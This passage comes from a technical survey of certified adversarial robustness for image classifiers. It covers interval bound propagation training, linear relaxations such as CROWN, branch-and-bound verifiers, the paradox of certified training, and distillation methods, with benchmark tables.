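The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images, 4.3 for 1,000 and 43 for ten, whatever the size of the network or the number of pixels. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images, which gives a margin of 13.6 points. Their figures are therefore rough, but a 50-point rise in attack error is far too large to be chance.

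The 2018 CIFAR-10 network had 3,204 certified images out of 10,000, a certified accuracy of 32.04%. Subtracting the margin gives 30.7%. Together, the inequality and the theorem show with 95% confidence that no adversary restricted to the ball can push this network's accuracy on new images below that figure.

That statement requires test images that played no part in training or choosing the network. New images must also come from the same distribution as the test images before the adversary alters them. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, show how this second condition can fail. They planted a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a special pattern in the input. Ordinary test images don't contain the pattern, so a network with a backdoor can have a good certified rate that no longer applies once an attacker adds the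 pattern to the network's inputs.

### What certification guarantees for one new input

Researchers use certification during training, in evaluation and at run time, and Mangal and colleagues complain that people often use the term without distinguishing the three. The differences are clearest for someone who has a new image and wants to know whether to trust the network's answer.

Certified training guarantees nothing about that image. Training with a bound on the worst-case loss favours weights that are easier to certify, but the bound applies only to the training images. Some methods use only a heuristic that makes later certification easier.

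Evaluation on a test set estimates the probability that a new image can be certified. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) call this a distributional guarantee in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. For the 2018 CIFAR-10 network, there is roughly a 32% chance that the network classifies a random new image correctly and the verifier can certify it, but we can't determine from this rate whether that is true of a particular image.

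Run-time certification gives what Fischer and colleagues call an individual guarantee. A verifier checks each input as it arrives, and the network answers only if the check succeeds. Otherwise it abstains, and the system uses a fallback, such as a human operator. The true label is unknown at run time, so the verifier tests whether the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball.

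A certificate is still useful when the network receives an image that has already been altered. If the attacker moved the original by at most epsilon, the original lies in the epsilon-ball around the received image, so a certificate for that ball shows that the network would have given the original the same answer. This argument fails for some other alterations, such as rotation. Fischer and colleagues point out that rotating a digital image and then rotating it back does not restore the original pixels, so certifying against rotations takes extra work.

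A certificate that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer does not show that the answer is correct. A network that mistakes an unaltered cat for a dog may well be certified on that image, and one that always answers "frog" is certified on every image. A certificate may still be evidence of correctness. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that correctly classified inputs could, on average, be changed much more than misclassified ones before the prediction changed.

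The check has to be fast, and IBP is fast enough. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz bounds, which limit how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a program that computes such bounds once and reuses them for every output.

An image that fails the check may or may not have an adversarial example within the ball. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) described a check that flags every adversarial example within the ball but also some harmless images. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an adversary who cannot change a network's answer can still make it abstain on images that it would have classified correctly. An image may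 be robust at $\epsilon$ and yet lie less than $2\epsilon$ from an image that the network assigns to another class. If the attacker moves it towards that image by up to $\epsilon$, the ball around its new position can contain both predictions, and even a complete verifier must then reject it.

A certified answer is guaranteed under attack only if the original image has a certificate at twice the radius. Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an epsilon of 0.4 whose verified error, with the IBP check alone, is 4.53% at 0.2 and 15.01% at 0.4. A system that used this network with a run-time check at 0.2 would give certified, correct answers for 95.47% of unaltered test digits. If an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.2, the guaranteed share would drop to 84.99%. An ordinary certified rate at 0.2 does not show this drop.

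Lorenz and colleagues forced networks to abstain in a different way, by attacking the training data. Poisoning 1% of it reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker's pattern appeared in the input. The remaining certificates were still valid, but the fallback could then have to handle nearly all inputs, and it may be slower, more expensive or less accurate than the network.

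## The case for a loose bound that the network is trained to fit

Certified rates and run-time checks both need proofs, but interval bound propagation (IBP) proves almost nothing about ordinary networks because its bounds are too wide. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues kept the bound and trained the network to fit it. Training that rewards good IBP bounds can find weights for which those bounds are nearly exact, so it matters little how loose IBP is on networks not trained for it.

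### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For an image with margins $m_i$ over the rival classes, this loss is

$$\ell(m) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

The loss falls as any margin grows. If we replace each margin with $\underline{m}_i$, the lower limit that IBP computes for the epsilon ball, the result is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball. Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the two losses:

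$$L = \kappa\,\ell(m) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\underline{m}).$$

The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the unaltered image counts.

The network worked by hand earlier has hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1, 0), both margins are 0.5 and the clean loss is 0.79. At an epsilon of 0.2, IBP with the merged last layer gives lower bounds of 0.1 and −0.3 on the margins, which give a loss of 1.18. The true worst loss in the ball is 1.03.

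Multiplying both weights on $x_2$ by a factor $c$, which starts at 1, changes the IBP limits to $0.5 - (1+c)\epsilon$ and $0.5 - 2(1+c)\epsilon$. The clean margins stay the same because $x_2$ is 0 at this input. Lowering $c$ therefore reduces the worst-case loss without raising the clean loss, so gradient descent will lower it. Once $c$ is below 0.25, IBP certifies the input at an epsilon of 0.2. At $c = 0$ the IBP limits are exact, and the network ignores $x_2$. That does no harm here, but it would raise the clean error if other inputs could not be classified correctly without $x_2$.

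Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and an epsilon of zero, which is ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues then gradually lowered $\kappa$ to 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result, while raising epsilon linearly to its final value. On CIFAR-10, the increase in epsilon took 50,000 of the 100,000 training steps. The increase has to be slow because the intervals inside a large network can grow extremely wide before the weights have adapted.

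The final training epsilon can also be larger than the one used for testing. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Gowal and colleagues trained with an epsilon 10% above the target. On MNIST, the network with the lowest verified error at 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and a network trained at 0.4 had the lowest at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They report that robustness carries over better to new images when the training epsilon is larger. A likely reason is that networks usually do a little worse on new digits, and a training digit with a positive margin over the larger ball has some margin to spare over the smaller one.

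### The 2018 experiments

Gowal and colleagues trained three sizes of convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 versions had 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units, and the largest had 17 million weights. No one had previously published certified rates for a network with that many hidden units.

IBP made this possible because it needs little computation. On one graphics card, the small network took 1.5 seconds to pass through the MNIST training set in ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with PGD. A rival method from Eric Wong and colleagues, which trains on a tighter bound, took two minutes, and Gowal and colleagues could not scale it to their largest network. They used some of the time IBP saved to train for longer. Their CIFAR-10 runs made 3,200 passes through the data on 32 specialised processors. With 350 passes and smaller batches, the verified error at 8/255 was 71.70%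 instead of 67.96%.

A fair comparison of training methods needs a neutral verifier, since a network trained on one kind of bound may be easy to verify only with that bound. Gowal and colleagues therefore used the exact solver, with its limit of ten minutes per image. The limit had little effect on small networks. For a small network trained with the method of Wong and colleagues, the solver ran out of time on 58 of 10,000 digits at an epsilon of 0.3, so timeouts can add at most 0.58 percentage points to the verified error.

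The table gives results for IBP-trained networks. The last two columns both show verified error for the same network, one from the IBP check alone and one from the solver.

| Dataset | ε | Clean error | Attack error | Verified, IBP alone | Verified, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
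| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP training cut the verified error to less than half of the previous best, 19.32%. The exact solver verified only 16 more digits out of 10,000 than the IBP check did, so for these networks the IBP check gives nearly the same result with less compute.

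The CIFAR-10 result at 2/255 is less favourable. The solver certified 590 more images than IBP did, compared with 48 more at 8/255. With a small epsilon, excess width adds less to the training loss, so training probably does less to reduce it. This was also the only setting where IBP training did clearly worse than training with a tighter bound, for which Wong and colleagues had already published a verified error of 46.11%.

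The largest experiment used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and an epsilon of 1/255. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, too many for the exact solver, so its verified error of 93.87% comes from IBP alone. It was the first provably robust ImageNet model with a lower verified error than always giving the same answer, but its clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

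Training on PGD examples gave a clean error of 51.52% and an attack error of 70.03%, while the IBP network had an attack error of 90.88%. Nobody could certify the PGD-trained network, but it would be as vulnerable as the IBP network only if PGD had missed adversarial examples for more than 2,000 of the 2,997 images that survived the attack. A failure that large is possible but would be surprising for a network of this type, so someone might reasonably prefer the uncertified network.

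### The paradox of certified training

Training with a tighter relaxation often leads to lower certified accuracy than training with a looser one, even though tighter relaxations usually prove more about a given network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared IBP with four tighter relaxations, all of which partly track how units depend on shared inputs.

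They first measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network by trying to certify the test digits at 100 radii from 0 to 0.07. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Epsilon was 0.3 on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy. The averages in its second column were calculated from the areas under their curves.

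| Relaxation | Ordinary MNIST network, average | Trained on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 10% | 86.8% | 29.0% | no | no |
| hBox | 25% | 83.7% | 20.0% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 31% | 75.4% | 24.3% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 43% | 69.8% | 22.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 48% | 70.2% | out of memory | yes | yes |

IBP was by far the weakest on the ordinary network, but after training it gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

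If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy it can achieve is at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. For example, hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on the network with the highest certified accuracy under IBP, hBox certifies every image that IBP does. Since hBox did worse in their experiments, gradient descent must have failed to find weights that good. They give two reasons for this.

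One is that the loss can jump. For example, a single unit might output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts $w$. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below with one of two straight lines, depending on whether the input range is mostly negative or mostly positive. When $w$ is 0 or slightly negative, the output's lower limit is 1, which is exact. When $w$ is slightly positive, CROWN switches lines and the limit drops to $w$, which is close to 0. This drop can't be detected from the gradient, which describes only the slope on one side.

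hBox has jumps for a different reason. It uses plain intervals for a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, and switches to an exact rule once the input cannot be negative. If a network subtracts one copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ from another, the answer is always 0, but the lower limit from hBox approaches −2 as $w$ rises to 1 and then leaps to 0. IBP and DeepZ bounds never jump, because small changes in the weights always produce small changes in the limits.

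The other reason is sensitivity, a measure of how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient and asked what kind of function of $\delta$ the output limits are. For IBP they consist of straight pieces. DeepZ and CROWN use slopes of the form $u/(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the limits on a ReLU's input, and later layers multiply and add these fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

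$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of units per layer and $B$ counts the blocks of a ReLU and an affine layer after the first such block. With 100 units per layer and three affine layers, $B$ is 1 and the limit on the degree is 60,000. Functions like this can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The table fits this explanation, but five relaxations are weak evidence, since IBP differs from the others in several ways at once. In an experiment that separates the causes better, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount at both ends. They compared this with a version that widened the intervals by less, but by an amount that jumped as the limits moved. At one setting, the fixed widening reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The tighter version reached 81.8% with few jumps but only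 57.0% with many. With somewhat more widening, the version with many jumps fell to 11.3%, no better than labeling every digit a one. Tightness therefore helps training, but enough jumps can outweigh that benefit.

Jovanović and colleagues tried many variants of the tighter relaxations with fewer jumps or lower sensitivity. Improving one property often worsened another, and none of the variants beat IBP.

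### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are to blame, tighter relaxations should win once someone removes them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over random changes $\eta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

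Balauca and colleagues prove that averaging the loss over random changes makes its local optima less sharp and, if the original loss does not grow too fast, removes its jumps. The effect depends on the size of the changes, $\sigma$. On one small network, a $\sigma$ of $10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ flattened the loss almost completely.

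Exact averaging is impossible, so they estimated the slope with PGPE, which tries random changes to the weights in opposite pairs and compares the losses. They applied it to IBP and to DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN, on networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. They then certified every network with a complete verifier, so a weak training bound could not lower the score by failing to prove robustness. The table gives certified accuracy.

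| Setting | IBP, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, ordinary | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

IBP beats DeepPoly in every row with ordinary gradients, but smoothing reverses the order in every row. The reversal supports the explanation, though less strongly than it appears to, because PGPE gives noisy estimates and made IBP worse by three to four percentage points throughout. At 8/255 it made DeepPoly slightly worse too, so the reversal there comes entirely from IBP's larger drop. Smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP only at the two smaller epsilons. The clearest support is MNIST at 0.3, where smoothing raised DeepPoly by 7.6 points.

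PGPE is also extremely slow, with some runs taking more than a week on eight graphics cards. For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues therefore tried a faster method, which averages the ordinary gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. This average does not always give the slope of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps, but the method worked well at small epsilons. On a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, at an epsilon of 2/255, it raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly from 53.16% to 54.91%. IBP reached 45.36%, and MTL-IBP, which mixes IBP with attacks during training, reached 53.81%.

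In that comparison, DeepPoly was almost eight points ahead of IBP before any smoothing, so the paradox does not always hold. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large epsilons, and a tighter bound had already beaten IBP at 2/255 in the 2018 results.

At 8/255, the less compute-intensive smoothing left DeepPoly at 25.25%, below IBP's 29.12%. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights, they reached 29.25%, a gain over IBP of 13 images in 10,000. They suspect that a network has to be more heavily constrained to be certifiable at a large epsilon, and that DeepPoly does not constrain it enough. If they are right, IBP training does well at large epsilons partly because its bound is loose. To keep a loose bound small, the network has to take a simple form that verifiers can handle.

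### The price in clean accuracy

One objection is that IBP training selects unusually constrained networks. Few useful networks come close to having the matching signs that make IBP exact unless they are trained to. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP-trained networks contained mostly values near zero, and concluded that IBP "strongly limits the capacity of the underlying network". A low verified error might then show only that a loose bound is adequate for a heavily constrained network.

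*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 73.55% for a PGD-trained, seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tuned IBP network of Mao and colleagues has the same architecture and reaches 48.51%. The verifier certified none of the ten images tried on the PGD-trained network. IBP training therefore lowers clean accuracy by 25 points but makes proofs possible for about a third of the images.

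Defenders of IBP can answer that the proofs are valid however the network was trained. The verified error is an upper bound on the trained network's true robust error, even if IBP would give worse bounds on every other network. This seems right, and it means that training to the bound differs from teaching to the test, because a network cannot pass a sound check at an image unless it is robust there. It does not show that the certified network is the better one to use.

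A second reply is that larger networks can make up for the constraint. On MNIST at 0.4, Gowal and colleagues found that the median verified error over ten training runs, measured by IBP alone, fell from 24.94% for their small network to 18.02% for the medium one and 16.33% for the large one. Xie and Alanwar cite a related finding that IBP training tightens the bounds once a network is wide enough. However, Jovanović and colleagues say that networks larger than theirs improve the results only marginally.

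Better training has reduced the loss of clean accuracy at small epsilons. At 2/255, plain IBP on the seven-layer network has a clean accuracy of 67.49% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%, while MTL-IBP reaches 78.82% and 64.41%. At 8/255, the two differ by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* still describes the loss of clean accuracy as significant for the best available methods.

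### Adversarial distillation

PGD-trained networks are accurate but hard to certify, so it is natural to have a certifiable network learn from one. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduced CC-Dist, a version for certified training in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues proposed AD-CERT, a simpler version that uses only the teacher's class probabilities.

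Each training step starts with a PGD attack on the student, which turns an image $x$ into an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$. The teacher sees the original and the student sees the altered one. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

$P$ stands for a network's class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst-case loss from the 2018 method. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

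Melis and colleagues show that the first term has the same effect on the student as ordinary training on adversarial examples with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. These probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher gives a cat image a probability of 80% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the ideal margin between the two is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. With the true label alone, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favors a larger margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, but they have not tested this separately.

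The table compares the accuracies of AD-CERT, its teachers and plain IBP, all on the seven-layer architecture. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Setting | Teacher: clean / under attack | AD-CERT: clean / under attack / certified | IBP: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.85% / 94.64% / 93.98% | 98.54% / 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% / 65.08% | 67.49% / 55.99% |
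| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% / 35.84% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% / 28.19% | 26.77% / 19.82% |

The gains over plain IBP are large at the two small epsilons on photographs. On TinyImageNet, the student's clean accuracy is less than seven points below its teacher's, and certified accuracy rises from 19.82% to 28.19%. At 8/255, the gap in clean accuracy is almost 20 points, and the student's certified accuracy is only about half a point above IBP's.

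AD-CERT's lead over the best earlier methods for ReLU networks is much smaller, between 0.3 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In a second comparison in the same paper, its certified accuracy at 8/255 was 35.60% instead of 35.84%, so part of the lead could be chance or tuning. CC-Dist's published certified accuracy is slightly lower than AD-CERT's, but its clean accuracy is higher, for example 81.55% at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, below the published 64.60%, though they acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, well above every ReLU network in the comparison.

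AD-CERT needs only a small weight, $\alpha$, on its IBP term. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As $\alpha$ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. With so little weight on the IBP term, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier produces them after training. That verifier combines linear bounds with branch and bound, so it can certify images on which the IBP check would fail.

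## The case for measuring with tighter bounds

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 80.11% of the unaltered test images correctly. At an epsilon of 2/255, IBP proves the network robust on none of the test images, while a stronger verifier proves it robust on 63.24% with the same weights. The network's verified error is therefore 100% or 36.76%, depending on the verifier, and both figures are valid upper bounds on its true robust error. Because a weak verifier can make a robust network appear to have no robustness, many researchers measure with the tightest bounds they can feasibly compute.

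### Straight lines instead of boxes

IBP is loose because it treats related values as independent. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Andrews, Kim and Mishra, 2026) calls this the dependency problem and mentions affine arithmetic as a remedy. Affine arithmetic writes each quantity as a linear combination of shared terms, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Linear relaxation similarly bounds each unit in a network by linear functions of earlier units, so contributions from the same input can still cancel.

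Affine layers are linear already, so only the activations need approximating. Suppose that the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and the relaxation is exact. If $l < 0 < u$, researchers call the ReLU unstable and enclose it between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

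The upper line joins the ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the graph lies on or below it. The lower line passes through the origin. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative.

Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true value is 0 when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when it is negative, so $y$ ranges from 0 to 1. IBP gives the ReLU a range of 0 to 1 and $-x$ a range of −1 to 1, and adds them to get −1 to 2. With the two lines, the bounds are

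$$-(1-\alpha)\,x \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - x = \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

The upper bound is at most 1, which is exact. The lower bound is at worst $-(1-\alpha)$. A slope of 0 therefore gives the range −1 to 1, and a slope of 1 gives the exact range, 0 to 1.

The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ alone, a slope of 0 gives the exact lower limit of 0, whereas a slope of 1 gives −1.

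### Working backwards from the margin

CROWN, one of the relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues compared with IBP in training, applies these lines from the output back to the input. It starts with a margin, written as a linear function of the last hidden units. To find a lower limit, it replaces every hidden unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and every one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. Then it substitutes the affine layer before them, collects terms and moves on to the next layer back. At the end, the margin is at least $\sum_j A_j x'_j + c$ for every altered image $x'$, and the smallest value of this expression over the epsilon ball is

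$$\sum_j A_j x_j \;-\; \epsilon \sum_j |A_j| \;+\; c.$$

CROWN takes absolute values only once, after terms of opposite sign have had the chance to cancel.

In the example worked by hand earlier, IBP gave a lower limit of −0.3 for the margin over rival B, $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$, at an epsilon of 0.2. Both ReLUs are stable at that epsilon, so CROWN can substitute $x_1 + x_2$ for $h_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$ for $h_2$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, which raises the lower limit to the true minimum of 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

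The method needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every unstable ReLU before it can draw the lines. Full CROWN finds them with a separate backward calculation for each hidden unit. The seven-layer network that most papers on certified training use has about 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, so this takes far more computation than IBP's two passes. A version that needs less computation takes $l$ and $u$ from IBP and runs the backward calculation only for the nine margins.

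CROWN also chooses slopes by a fixed rule, 1 if $u$ is greater than $|l|$ and 0 otherwise. In the example above, $u = |l|$, so CROWN picks 0 and gets the looser range. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower limit. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any point, and a positive lower limit is still a proof.

### Exact solvers and branch and bound

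Sometimes no slope is good enough. If a network subtracts one copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from another, the answer is always 0. With the lower line for the first copy and the upper line for the second, the bound for $x$ between −1 and 1 is

$$\alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} = \Big(\alpha - \frac12\Big)x - \frac12,$$

and its minimum is −0.5 at the best slope, $\alpha = 0.5$. To do better, a verifier has to take account of the bend in the ReLU.

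The exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues does this by mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$, it adds a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,d, \qquad a \le z - l(1-d).$$

These conditions force $a = z$ when $d$ is 1 and $a = 0$ when $d$ is 0. If $d$ may also be a fraction, the last two conditions together give exactly the upper line of the linear relaxation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out this close relationship and suggests tightening the bounds by constraining groups of ReLUs jointly instead of relaxing each one alone. General-purpose solvers handle only modest networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that calls such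 a solver only for very small networks, and only if quicker bounds have failed.

For larger networks, the usual method is branch and bound. As *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two parts, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. The ReLU is linear in each part, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier closes a part if all margins there are positive and splits it again otherwise. Closing every part proves that the image is robust, while finding a misclassified point in any part shows that it is not.

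With linear bounds, one split is enough to show that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ is never negative. The active part gives $x - x = 0$, and the inactive part gives $-x$, which is between 0 and 1. With IBP, the same split leaves a lower limit of −1 in the active part, because IBP treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. Cutting the input range into pieces of width 0.01 would only raise the limit to −0.01. Branch and bound can use any sound bounding method, but loose bounds make it slow.

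De Palma and colleagues' verifier first tries IBP and CROWN on an image. If both fail, it splits the problem into parts by splitting ReLUs. It gives priority to ReLUs with a large triangle between the upper line and the graph, since these probably contribute most to the looseness. On every part, it also runs the network at the input where the lower bound is smallest, which is a good candidate for an adversarial example. It uses some of these inputs to start a 500-step attack.

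Each split adds information that verifiers have not always used. Splitting the first of the two subtracted copies restricts $x$ to positive values in one part and negative values in the other. If the verifier keeps the old limits of −1 and 1 for the second copy, the lower bound on the difference is still −0.5 in both parts, and it has to split the second copy too. If it recomputes those limits, the second copy becomes stable and the bound is exactly 0. Recomputing everything after every split takes too much computation in large networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear constraints from each split to tighten the limits on other units with little computation. On one set of control problems, this cut the number of parts from 142 million to 5.3 million.

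Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound. The β part adds the condition from each split to the bound calculation. The verifier can also add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude combinations of values no input can produce. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools.

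The table shows the lower limits for the two small examples, whose true minimum is 0 in both cases.

| Method | ReLU(x) − x | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1 | −1 | About two ordinary passes |
| CROWN, slope 0 | −1 | −1 | A backward calculation for each bounded unit |
| α-CROWN, best slope | 0 | −0.5 | Many rounds of backward calculations |
| Branch and bound | 0 | 0 | Bounds for every part, from a few to billions |
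| Mixed-integer programming | 0 | 0 | Also a search over cases, usually practical only for small networks |

With $n$ unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may need to split the problem into up to $2^n$ parts. Zhou and colleagues mention a network with 800 to 1,600 of them, so the limit would be at least $2^{800}$. Real runs finish because most parts are resolved before all their unstable ReLUs have been split. Even so, one of their proofs about the control of a four-rotor drone required 1.1 billion parts and took 22 hours. Without the new constraints, the verifier had not finished after three days.

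Verification is NP-complete, but this does not establish a minimum running time. The limit of $2^n$ parts applies to branch and bound, not to every algorithm. A single adversarial example can end the search early, whereas a proof of robustness by cases has to cover every case.

### Training for a stronger verifier

If a powerful verifier will measure the finished network, training does not have to make IBP's own bounds tight. Three methods take increasing advantage of this.

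CROWN-IBP takes the limits on hidden units from IBP and works backwards from the margins, as described above, to get tighter lower limits on them. It uses these early in training and gradually shifts to plain IBP limits through a weighted average of the two. Both are valid lower limits, so their average is too, and the resulting loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

SABR gives up that guarantee. It runs a PGD attack on the training image and then applies IBP to a small box near the point the attack found. The box has radius $\lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts its centre inwards where necessary to keep the box inside the epsilon ball. At $\lambda = 1$ the box is the whole ball and the loss is the ordinary IBP loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the box is a single point and the loss is the PGD loss. For values in between, a worse point may lie in the ball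 but outside the box, so Kaulen and colleagues call the loss "unsound".

MTL-IBP is simpler and mixes the two losses directly:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The true worst-case loss lies between $L_{\text{attack}}$ and $L_{\text{IBP}}$, so the mixture of the two can fall below it. If the attack loss is 1, the true worst-case loss 1.1 and the IBP loss 20, a weight of 0.004 on the IBP loss gives a mixture of 1.076, which is too low to be an upper bound. De Palma and colleagues used that weight on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

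"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a family of losses expressive if one parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR and MTL-IBP both qualify. The methods gave similar results when tuned in the same way, which is evidence that being able to adjust the balance matters more than the exact formula. The attack is essential at a small epsilon. When MTL-IBP was trained at 2/255 with the original image in place of the attacked one, certified accuracy was 36.09%, even though the IBP weight had been increased to make verification easier.

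In experiments by De Palma and colleagues, training with the most accurate estimate of the worst-case loss did not produce the best networks. They approximated the true worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. At 2/255, the networks with the best balance of clean and robust performance came from losses above this value, and at 8/255 from losses below it.

Training on an unsound loss can leave a network with few certificates, but those certificates are still valid because, as with AD-CERT, a separate verifier produces them after training.

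### One network under three verifiers

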